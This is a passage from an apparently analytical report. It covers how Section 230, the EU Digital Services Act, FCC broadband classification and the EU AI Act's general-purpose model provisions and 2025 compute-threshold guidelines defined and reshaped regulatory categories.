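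Repeal is losing several of its leading supporters. Graham died in July 2026 (OPB, *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP nomination to replace her late brother*, 2026). Durbin retires in January 2027. Blackburn must resign from the Senate to become governor of Tennessee (Associated Press, *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026). The repeal bills lapse when the new Congress meets, so anyone who wants repeal will have to reintroduce it.

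A narrower measure, the STOP CSAM Act on child sexual abuse material, had better prospects in early December. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators had put it into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. The Act would let victims sue online services that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promote or facilitate such abuse. According to *美國國防授權法案協商中的 STOP CSAM Act 與端對端加密* (2026), a news digest by the anoni.net community, the June text also covers services that host the material and bars Section 230 from limiting these suits. The House's version of the defence bill lacked the measure, and on 5 December negotiators had not yet published a joint text.

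A service sued for knowingly or recklessly hosting the material could defend itself by proving that it removed the material in time after learning of it. For this one kind of content, American law would have something close to the notice rule that *Zeran* rejected. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, objects on behalf of EFF that the bill threatens everyone who uses encrypted messaging, because a court could find a service reckless about messages it cannot read. Under the June text, using encryption cannot by itself make a company liable but can count as evidence, so a small service might have to go to trial to show that it did nothing wrong.

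Congress has also been adding duties without changing platforms' immunity. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. In June 2026 the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. It omits the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, setting up a clash with the House, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. These attempts at layering can pass without agreement about what should replace Section 230.

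### Design claims and recommendations

The courts went further than Congress by deciding that some of what a platform does is not publishing other people's information. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a car crash sued the maker of Snapchat. The car had reached 123 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of its occupants had opened a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed. The parents alleged that many young users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour.

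The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230(c)(1) did not protect Snap against a claim by parents that it had designed a dangerous product. Snap could have designed a safer one without removing or altering anything its users posted, and the claim didn't depend on the content of any message. The court did not decide whether Snap's filter was negligently designed.

The Supreme Court had its first chance to interpret Section 230(c)(1) in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State attackers in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The justices ruled in a similar case against Twitter that such facts did not amount to aiding terrorism. They therefore sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court the same day without deciding whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

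In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit ruled that Section 230 does not protect TikTok's algorithmic recommendations. TikTok's algorithm had shown ten-year-old Nylah Anderson a video of a "Blackout Challenge" in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. A few weeks before the ruling, the Supreme Court had reasoned in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges users' posts. The Third Circuit inferred that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, and so were not information provided by another.

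The inference is open to a serious objection. A newspaper also expresses itself when it chooses which letters to print, yet it is legally their publisher, and "publisher" is the word Section 230 uses. If selecting content made it the platform's own speech, the same would have been true of Prodigy's choices about its bulletin boards, which Congress meant to protect. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that recommending content is part of publishing it, and the Fourth Circuit agreed in 2025, after *Anderson*. The same recommendation may therefore be immune in Virginia but grounds for a lawsuit in Pennsylvania.

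Design claims reached juries in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health through Instagram and YouTube. Meta then asked the judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta argued that she was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms.

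That argument has some force, since people would not scroll for hours through a feed with no content. But almost every product that carries content is useless without it, and the question in *Lemmon* was what the company would have to do to avoid liability. A company could turn off automatic playback or send fewer notifications at night without reading any posts, but a duty to stop recommending harmful videos would require it to judge the videos. The immunity still applies where a complaint concerns only the content. In the same month as the Los Angeles verdict, a federal judge dismissed a proposed class action over fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. Eslinger (2026), in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*, reports that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped to create the advertisements.

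### A defence to liability, not an immunity from suit

Thousands of similar suits by individuals, school districts and state attorneys general were proceeding together before a federal judge in California. The judge held that Section 230 barred some claims and let others go ahead. Meta appealed immediately, which defendants normally cannot do. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, decided on 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that it had no jurisdiction over the appeal.

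Parties in federal court usually cannot appeal until there is a final judgment. An exception, the collateral order doctrine, allows an immediate appeal from a ruling that conclusively decides an important issue separate from the merits and that an appeals court could not effectively review after trial. Whether a ruling denying Section 230 protection meets the last condition depends on whether the statute protects companies only from being held liable or also from being sued, because an appeal after trial can restore only the first protection.

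Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the panel, found no explicit guarantee against trial. Meta relied on a sentence in Section 230(e)(3), which provides that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that because the second half covers liability, the first must cover the suit itself. Nguyen read the whole sentence as a rule of preemption. Congress may have named causes of action and liability separately to cover both court orders that award no damages and liability that state agencies impose without a lawsuit. She pointed out that the sentence was not in the House bill and was added late, among what the committee report called "minor modifications". Congress can be explicit when it wants to spare defendants a trial, as it was in an antitrust statute that mentions the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial".

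Meta's appeal also failed the other two conditions. The trial judge had been willing to reconsider Section 230 later, so the ruling was not conclusive. To apply Section 230, a court must examine what each claim accuses the company of doing, so the question is tied to the merits. Nguyen conceded that the Ninth Circuit had used the word "immunity" "somewhat loosely" in earlier cases. But it had never decided this point, and the only appeals court that had, the Tenth Circuit in 2016, reached the same conclusion.

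Defenders of Section 230 objected. Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), written for EFF, argues that the panel made part of the statute redundant and ignored the full court's ruling on Roommates.com. In that case Kozinski had said that the section must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles", not merely from ultimate liability. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), quoted Kozinski's warning about "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Masnick argues that the whole benefit of the law is getting bad cases dismissed early, because a company that fears years of litigation will delete whatever might provoke it. EFF adds that this will affect smaller services most.

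The objection about precedent is the weaker of the two. It is fair to criticise the panel for citing the Roommates.com decision several times without addressing its passage about legal battles. But Kozinski was explaining how judges should decide close cases, and nobody had asked the court when a losing defendant could appeal. No appeals court had squarely recognised a right to appeal immediately, though Masnick writes as if companies already had one.

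The objection about cost is stronger. Trials are expensive, so a protection that arrives only after one is worth much less to a small forum, even if the forum always wins in the end. But judges can still dismiss cases early under the ruling, and a trial judge can still permit an immediate appeal. Meta had asked for permission on one set of claims and been refused. The risk is therefore to a forum whose trial judge wrongly denies its motion to dismiss and then won't let it appeal before trial.

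EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, points out in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the panel did not decide whether Section 230 covers Instagram's design. The panel also declined to delay the first federal trial, with jury selection due to start in Oakland two days later, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026).

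### Europe keeps its classes and adds duties

When the European Union replaced the liability rules of its E-Commerce Directive with the Digital Services Act of 2022, it kept all three classes (mere conduit, caching and hosting) in nearly the same words, along with the ban on general monitoring duties. It also added a rule that a service does not lose its protection merely by looking for illegal content on its own initiative, which settled in Europe the problem that *Stratton Oakmont* had created in New York.

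The EU's Digital Services Act added new categories and duties to the existing ones. Within the class of hosts, it defines online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. A higher tier covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A host must offer a way to report illegal content and give reasons when it removes something. A platform must also handle complaints about its decisions. Companies in the higher tier must assess the risks that their services pose, for example to children or elections, take steps to reduce them and pay for independent audits. The European Commission can fine these companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, even if they are not liable for any particular post.

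In the example of the pop song and the accusation of theft, the video site's liability to the neighbour still depends on the rule from 2000. But the site must now provide the neighbour with a working complaint form and, if it takes the video down, explain why to the person who posted it. Search engines gained duties but still have no liability class of their own.

In December 2025 a claimant at the EU's Court of Justice avoided the intermediary class, as in *Lemmon*, by relying on law that applies a different test to the same company. The facts were much like Zeran's. Someone had placed an anonymous advertisement on a Romanian site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, which would ordinarily satisfy the hosting rule. But the court held that the site was also responsible for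 the woman's personal data under data protection law, that it should have checked such an advertisement before publishing it, and that its status as a host did not exempt it.

### Broadband moves between two categories

The FCC's classification is older than any of these. In 1980 the FCC divided the services sold over telephone lines into "basic" service, which transmitted what the customer sent, and "enhanced" service, in which a computer did something more with the information. Telephone companies had to offer basic service as common carriers, on reasonable terms and without unreasonable discrimination. Enhanced services were largely unregulated. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the two categories with "telecommunications service" and "information service" but kept the division of duties.

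Internet access transmits data unchanged, but it also comes with functions such as looking up addresses and storing copies of pages. The FCC has repeatedly changed its position on which matters more.

| Year | Who decided | Classification of broadband access |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | FCC | Transmission over telephone lines (DSL) is a telecommunications service |
| 2002 | FCC | Cable broadband is an information service |
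| 2005 | Supreme Court, then FCC | The Court upholds the cable ruling, and the FCC moves DSL to match |
| 2015 | FCC, by 3 votes to 2 | Telecommunications service |
| 2017 | FCC, by 3 votes to 2 | Information service |
| 2024 | FCC, by 3 votes to 2 | Telecommunications service, but a court suspended the order before it took effect |
| 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Information service |

The 2005 decision, *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X*, made the later reversals possible. The Ninth Circuit had held in 2000 that cable broadband included a telecommunications service, and it followed that precedent when it rejected the FCC's 2002 ruling. The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit, six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the statute was ambiguous about what cable companies "offer", and that the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984 required courts to accept an agency's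 reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency could depart from an earlier court decision unless that court had found the statute unambiguous. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that cable companies offered a telecommunications service, just as a pizzeria that delivers offers delivery. Thomas had renounced the decision by 2020.

While *Brand X* governed, three of the FCC's five commissioners could move an entire industry from one category to the other, but the category still limited the rules they could impose. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's rules against blocking and discriminating between websites, because the rules treated broadband companies as common carriers while the FCC classified broadband as an information service. To restore the rules, the commission had to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service, which it did in 2015. It also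 waived most of the old telephone duties, including price controls, so a "telecommunications service" in 2015 carried far fewer duties than Congress had in mind in 1996.

After the FCC repealed the federal net neutrality duties in 2017, California passed its own version in 2018. In 2019 an appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to block all such state laws in advance, so a company could leave the federal category and still face similar rules in California.

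The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in June 2024, two months after the FCC's latest reversal. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute without deferring to the agency and held that broadband providers offer an information service. Congress can still change that classification, and another appeals court might disagree with it, but a new majority of commissioners can no longer change it simply by preferring another reasonable reading of the statute.

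The two American classifications are also connected through the wording of Section 230, which defines an interactive computer service as "any information service, system, or access software provider" of a certain kind and specifically includes services that provide access to the internet. When the FCC returned broadband to the information service category in 2017, it cited that wording as evidence that Congress regarded internet access as an information service. Blackburn's draft would preserve the same words in Section 223, so that evidence would remain in the statute even if the immunity were completely repealed.

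### How strongly the categories bind

The definitions have been the most durable part of all three systems. Neither Congress nor the EU has abandoned its original classes, although both have had plenty of time and willing sponsors for a change. The classification of particular firms and activities has been less stable. Broadband companies changed category by administrative vote. Social media companies stayed within Section 230, but courts moved some of their activities outside it, such as design and, in one circuit, recommendations. Duties changed most in Europe, where legislators could add to them without reopening the debate over liability.

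It is harder to say that any of this is lock-in. Supporters of repealing Section 230 had not agreed on a replacement, and a sunset clause was meant to force that agreement later. Their failure so far is better evidence of disagreement than of switching costs. FOSTA and the defence bill suggest that Congress can narrow the immunity when the subject is specific enough and the victims are sympathetic enough.

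The broadband history fits the theory of early advantage even less well. If the first decision had been decisive, DSL would still be a telecommunications service. The classification became fixed because the agency lost its power to revise it, and the timing was partly luck. Opponents challenged the 2024 order in several appeals courts, and federal procedure assigns such cases to one court by random draw. The draw sent the case to the Sixth Circuit instead of the District of Columbia Circuit, which had upheld classification as a telecommunications service in 2016.

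## How the EU AI Act got its categories, 2021–2024

When the European Commission proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 April 2021, it took the categories from EU law on the safety of products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and left alone the EU's existing rules for companies that carry other people's content. A company that builds an AI system became, in effect, a manufacturer. National governments and the European Parliament then argued for more than two years about general-purpose AI, which fits badly into product safety law, and eventually added a second set of categories for it.

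### A law for manufacturers

EU product rules place most duties on the manufacturer, because it designs the product and decides what it is for. The manufacturer checks the product against the legal requirements, signs a declaration that it complies and attaches the CE mark. Importers and distributors have lighter duties, and national market surveillance authorities can order a recall.

The Commission carried this scheme over to AI. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) shows the Commission's original wording with the governments' changes marked. "Provider" replaced "manufacturer" and covered whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, to put it on the market or into service under its own name. A "user" was any person or body using a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. For enforcement, any reference to a "product"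 in the EU's market surveillance regulation would include AI systems.

Most duties applied only to high-risk systems. Some systems qualified because they were part of an already regulated product, such as a medical device, and others because their use appeared on a list that included recruitment. Classification depended on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

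The hiring tool from the earlier example fits this scheme well. The software firm sells it to rank applicants, so it is a high-risk system. The firm must manage the tool's risks, examine its training data and document how it works, and the retailer must follow the firm's instructions for using it.

The language model inside the tool does not fit the high-risk category, because its maker sells it for no particular job. On a strict reading, the model has no high-risk purpose, so its maker has no obligations, even though only the maker knows how the model was trained and on what data. On a broad reading, hiring, credit scoring and exam marking are all foreseeable uses, so the maker would have to prepare for every entry on the high-risk list before it had any customers. Some of the requirements make little sense without a purpose, since nobody can judge whether a system is accurate enough without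 knowing what it will do. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the proposal "a poor fit for foundation models".

### Three answers from the governments

The Commission's proposals become law only if both the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree. Governments take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months, and the one holding it writes the drafts. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic each treated general-purpose systems differently in their drafts.

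Slovenia's draft of November 2021 used a strict reading of "intended purpose". General-purpose systems would have none, and putting one on the market would not by itself trigger any duty. Anyone who then used such a system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a system that had one, would become the provider. This rule was easy to apply, but it made a software firm that built on another company's model fully responsible for a model it could not inspect.

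France deleted the Slovenian article in May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) required a general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose to meet most of the high-risk requirements itself, including those on risk management, data and accuracy. Wherever those requirements mentioned an intended purpose, makers of general-purpose systems were to read "possible use". They also had to give companies that built on their systems the information needed to comply. France's stated reason was "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", in this case among the model company, the software firm and the retailer.

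The French draft had two large exceptions, one for small and medium-sized companies and one for any maker that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions. A well-advised company would surely have added that exclusion, which might have led to the same result as Slovenia's draft. France tried to prevent this by requiring good faith and denying the second exception to makers with sufficient reason to expect misuse.

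The Czech presidency kept the French structure but left the details to the Commission. Under the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act took effect to specify how the high-risk requirements applied to general-purpose systems. It would do so in an implementing act, a secondary rule that national officials vote on in committee, so that governments would "keep the final say".

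The governments' ambassadors unanimously sent this text to ministers on 18 November 2022, and the ministers adopted it on 6 December. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, on 30 November. The same day, BusinessEurope, a federation of European business associations, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It argued that risk comes from uses, so duties should attach to uses. A paper by three governments made the same argument a year later.

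### Parliament's foundation models and deployers

The European Parliament was still working on its position in April 2023, when its negotiators drafted *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023). The draft repeated the French sentence about fair sharing almost word for word and added that downstream companies lack control over a model's development and have less bargaining power. The negotiators concluded that the makers of "foundational models" should have duties of their own, whatever anyone later did with the models. These duties included reducing foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, examining data for bias, testing throughout development and registering the model in an EU database.

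The April draft also went furthest in placing duties along the whole chain. A supplier and the provider of a high-risk system would have to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier owed. Unfair terms imposed by a larger company would not bind a small one. Model makers would have to collect identity documents and a promise of lawful use from each business customer, and check samples of what customers did. The final Act kept only the written agreements.

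Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). One of the adopted amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defined a foundation model as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Another defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold", but gave no figure. Under the April draft, a new EU AI Office would have issued guidelines on the threshold and kept a record of such runs, but the runs themselves would have triggered no duties. This seems to be how training compute entered the negotiations.

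Parliament also replaced "user" with "deployer" and left the rest of the definition as it was. The old word had probably become confusing once millions of people were using chatbots at home, since the definition excludes them. A separate amendment defined "affected person", which covers someone who is subject to a system without using it, such as a rejected applicant. The final Act kept "deployer" but does not define "affected person".

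The new name added no duties. Parliament separately proposed that deployers of high-risk systems assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. The final Act requires this mainly of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not have to do the assessment.

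### The November 2023 paper

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle their differences in meetings known as trilogues. After the trilogue of 24 October 2023, an agreement seemed near, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* (2023). Parliament had given up its demand for the same rules for all foundation models, and the most powerful models would carry stricter duties. But at a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and other large countries asked to withdraw the rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives walked out. *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, links the dispute to start-ups such as France's Mistral, which feared that the Act would kill European AI companies.

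Italy, France and Germany, the EU's three largest economies, then set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". For foundation models, they rejected "un-tested norms" and any two-tier system, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document describing the model's capabilities, limits and test results. The EU would introduce penalties only after an observation period, and only if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the breaches.

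The case for waiting was reasonable, since nobody had yet enforced a law on models in Europe. However, the proposed remedy was weak. If a model card misled the software firm about age bias, the firm could report it, but the model company would face no penalty during the observation period.

Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* described the three countries' paper as a U-turn. France had written the first draft that put duties on general-purpose systems, when it held the Council presidency in 2022. But a presidency is supposed to find a text that other governments will accept, so that draft may never have been what France itself preferred. The French developer Mistral was founded in 2023, after France wrote the draft.

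### Ten to the twenty-fifth

A compromise draft of 6 December 2023, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, contained nearly all of the final Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The draft marks its changes against an earlier Commission text, so the Commission evidently supplied much of the design. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *EU reaches deal on the AI Act*, listed the tiered approach to foundation models among the items new in the final stage.

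All developers of general-purpose models would have to provide documentation, and developers of models "with systemic risk" would also have to test them and reduce their risks. A model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the draft defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations a second would reach that total in about 23 days.

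According to the Commission, the threshold captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so it was just below the largest models of the day. The US government had chosen 10^26 operations for its reporting rule five weeks earlier. A compute threshold was convenient because a developer can calculate training compute before training ends, whereas there was no agreed test of "high-impact capabilities".

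The definition and the presumption will diverge over time. As the most advanced models improve, the capabilities that count as high-impact rise with them, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, as the Act allows. Developers whose models exceed the threshold but are no longer close to the most advanced can argue that those models pose no systemic risk, but they must show it.

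Both sides got some of what they wanted. The three governments got the distinction they had asked for between models and the systems built on them. Codes of practice became a recognised way to show compliance, and a note in the December draft suggests mentioning model cards. Developers that publish a model openly are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model is in the upper tier, which suited Mistral because it had published its first model openly. But the duties are binding, there are two tiers, and the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Parliament obtained some duties for every general-purpose model but had to accept that only providers of the largest would be required to reduce risks.

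### The definitions and what follows from them

The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) reproduces its articles. Four definitions in Article 3 largely determine which obligations apply to whom.

| Category | Whom or what it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, 3(3) | Whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, or puts the system into service, under its own name, for payment or free | Full manufacturer-style duties for a high-risk system; Articles 53 to 55 for a model |
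| Deployer, 3(4) | Whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity | For a high-risk system: follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, keep logs, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them |
| General-purpose AI model, 3(63) | A model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems, unless it is still in research, development or prototyping before release | Its provider owes duties whatever customers do with it |
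| Downstream provider, 3(68) | A provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, whether its own or another company's | A right to information about a general-purpose model from its maker |

The test for generality changed between drafts. In the French text of 2022, it depended on whether the provider intended the system for generally applicable functions, and in Parliament's text, on whether the developer had designed the model for generality. In the final Act, it depends on what the model can do, so a company cannot avoid the category by describing its model narrowly, as it might have done under the French test. But the final test is vague, since "significant generality" has no obvious lower limit. The December draft included a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, that gave a billion parameters (the values a model adjusts in training) as a guide.

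Article 25 governs movement between the roles. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

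The last case comes from Slovenia's text and could apply to the retailer. If the retailer cancels the hiring tool and instructs an ordinary office chatbot to rank the applications, it has arguably given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose and so takes on all the duties the software firm had. The chatbot's original provider stops being the provider of that system but must supply information and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. This exemption is a narrower form of France's disputed exception, and it could leave the retailer with a provider's duties but no documents from the chatbot's provider.

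Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose AI models. A model enters the upper tier, for models with "systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission may designate a model after an alert from a panel of scientists or on its own initiative. Its criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, compute, benchmark performance, the numbers of business and private users, and reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use the model. The Commission can therefore designate a model trained with far less than 10^25 operations.

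A provider whose model meets the capability test must notify the Commission within two weeks. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators and a separate account for downstream providers, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Providers of open models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements. All providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

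### Why the new rules went beside the old ones

Historical institutionalists would call the outcome layering, but the governments first tried something closer to conversion. Replacing "intended purpose" with "possible use" would have put general-purpose systems under the existing product requirements with little new text. But makers would have had to assess an open-ended list of possible uses. The Czech presidency's decision to leave the details to the Commission suggests that the governments had no ready solution to this problem.

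Nobody pushed hard to replace the product categories. Opponents of rules for models were the strongest defenders of the product approach, because it regulates applications. Parliament wanted more duties for model makers but did not want to free the makers of hiring tools from theirs. Adding rules for models was also quicker than replacing the categories. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) noted that lawmakers hoped to finish before the 2024 European elections. Replacing the categories would have meant reopening dozens of articles that used the word "provider" and that the two sides had largely settled.

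There is also a good reason to keep the older rules, which govern uses. They suit a harm like the rejected applicant's, while the upper tier targets risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Because the two sets of rules address different problems, the survival of the older one is poor evidence of a mistake.

The theory of layering usually concerns institutions that already work and have defenders with something to lose. In 2023 the AI Act was still a draft, no court had interpreted it, and few companies had spent much on complying with it, so increasing returns to the Act itself explain little. Any such returns came from older product law, whose standards bodies, testing laboratories and national authorities the Commission could use without building a new system. Parliament wanted risk duties for all models but gave them up because governments opposed them, apparently not because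 the categories were hard to rewrite.

National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. Article 25 explains when a company that changes someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, but the Act has no matching article for a company that changes someone else's model. If the software firm fine-tunes the language model for hiring, it is clearly the provider of the hiring tool. The legislators left the question of whether it also becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model to a recital, and the Commission had to answer it in guidelines in 2025.

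## The EU categories in use, 2025–2026

The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Act had left open how general a model must be to be covered and who becomes the provider of a modified one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, gave its interpretation of both points, based mainly on the amount of compute used in training.

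The guidelines are not binding on companies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and has said it will follow its own interpretation, so a company that disagrees must be ready to go to court. The Commission can also amend or withdraw the guidelines without asking Parliament or the Council, which makes the numbers in them much easier to change than the Act's definitions.

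### How much training makes a model general

The Commission's test for a general-purpose model is whether training took more than 10^23 operations and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. It chose this test because it decided it couldn't list the tasks such a model must perform. The 10^23 figure comes from the recital that mentions a billion parameters and "a large amount of data". For most large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

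In April 2025 the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* had proposed 10^22, which the same model reaches after 1.7 trillion tokens. According to a footnote in the final guidelines, the Commission raised the figure tenfold because several of the small models it first used as examples came from universities and research non-profits, and it decided that these didn't represent the models the Act should cover. The change was easy to make because the duties had not begun to apply and few companies could have spent much preparing for the lower figure.

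The test allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the category even if its training took 10^24 operations. The April draft listed a model trained only on computer code as another likely exception. The final guidelines drop that example and count code as a kind of text, which weakens the case for exempting a coding model.

The Commission also had to decide when a new version of a model counts as a new model. It treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, as a single model whose lifecycle starts with that run. In April it had considered treating a company's later version as a new model if the extra training used more than about 3 × 10^21 operations. Under the final rule, the company keeps one set of documents up to date and, if the model carries systemic risk, must assess that risk continuously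 before and after release.

The company must also keep counting compute after release, because fine-tuning adds to the total and can push a model over the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Companies make their own estimates and may be wrong by 30 percent, so one that reports 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. A company that trains a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) need not count the compute that trained the large one, so the small model can stay under the threshold while keeping much of the large one's ability. The Commission can still designate the small model as one with systemic risk.

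Open models below the systemic-risk tier are exempt from the documentation duties, but the Commission read that exemption strictly in some respects. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A model doesn't qualify if its licence limits use to research or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users, but proportionate safety restrictions are allowed. The company can't charge for the model, and offering it only on a website that carries paid advertisements counts as charging. The April draft also counted paid technical support as charging in most cases, but the final guidelines allow paid support if it is optional.

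### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission considers a company that modifies a model, such as a software firm that fine-tunes a language model for hiring, to be the model's provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its numerical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

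Suppose the original model has 100 billion parameters and its maker trained it on 10 trillion tokens. By the formula, training took 6 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold for a modifier is a third of that, 2 × 10^24. The software firm fine-tunes the model on a million old job applications of about a thousand tokens each. That takes 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a three-thousandth of the threshold, so the firm does not become a provider.

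The firm may not know the original figure. Model makers must report their compute to the authorities on request, but the European Commission's FAQ doesn't list compute among the things they must tell firms that build on their models. If the firm can neither find out nor estimate the figure, a fixed threshold applies: a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) when the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) when it doesn't.

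The model in the example is below the systemic-risk threshold, so if the firm couldn't find out the original model's training compute, its threshold for becoming a provider would fall from 2 × 10^24 operations to 3.3 × 10^22. Its fine-tuning would still be about 55 times too small to make it a provider. But a firm that used 10^23 operations would be a provider only if it couldn't find the original figure.

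The April draft used fixed compute thresholds for everyone, at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary models and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for those with systemic risk. The Commission switched to a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so modifying a large model would cross a fixed threshold more easily than modifying a small one.

The switch also seems to have opened a gap. Under the April draft, a modifier would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if the original and added compute combined exceeded 10^25 operations and it could be expected to know the original figure. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and modified with 2 × 10^24 would exceed that threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the final test, however, the modifier is not a provider, because the modification used less than a third of the original compute. The original maker never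 had to assess systemic risk either, because its own model was below the threshold. The Commission could still designate the modified model, or find the change significant even though it used less than a third of the original compute.

A modifier that becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk has to document only its changes and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

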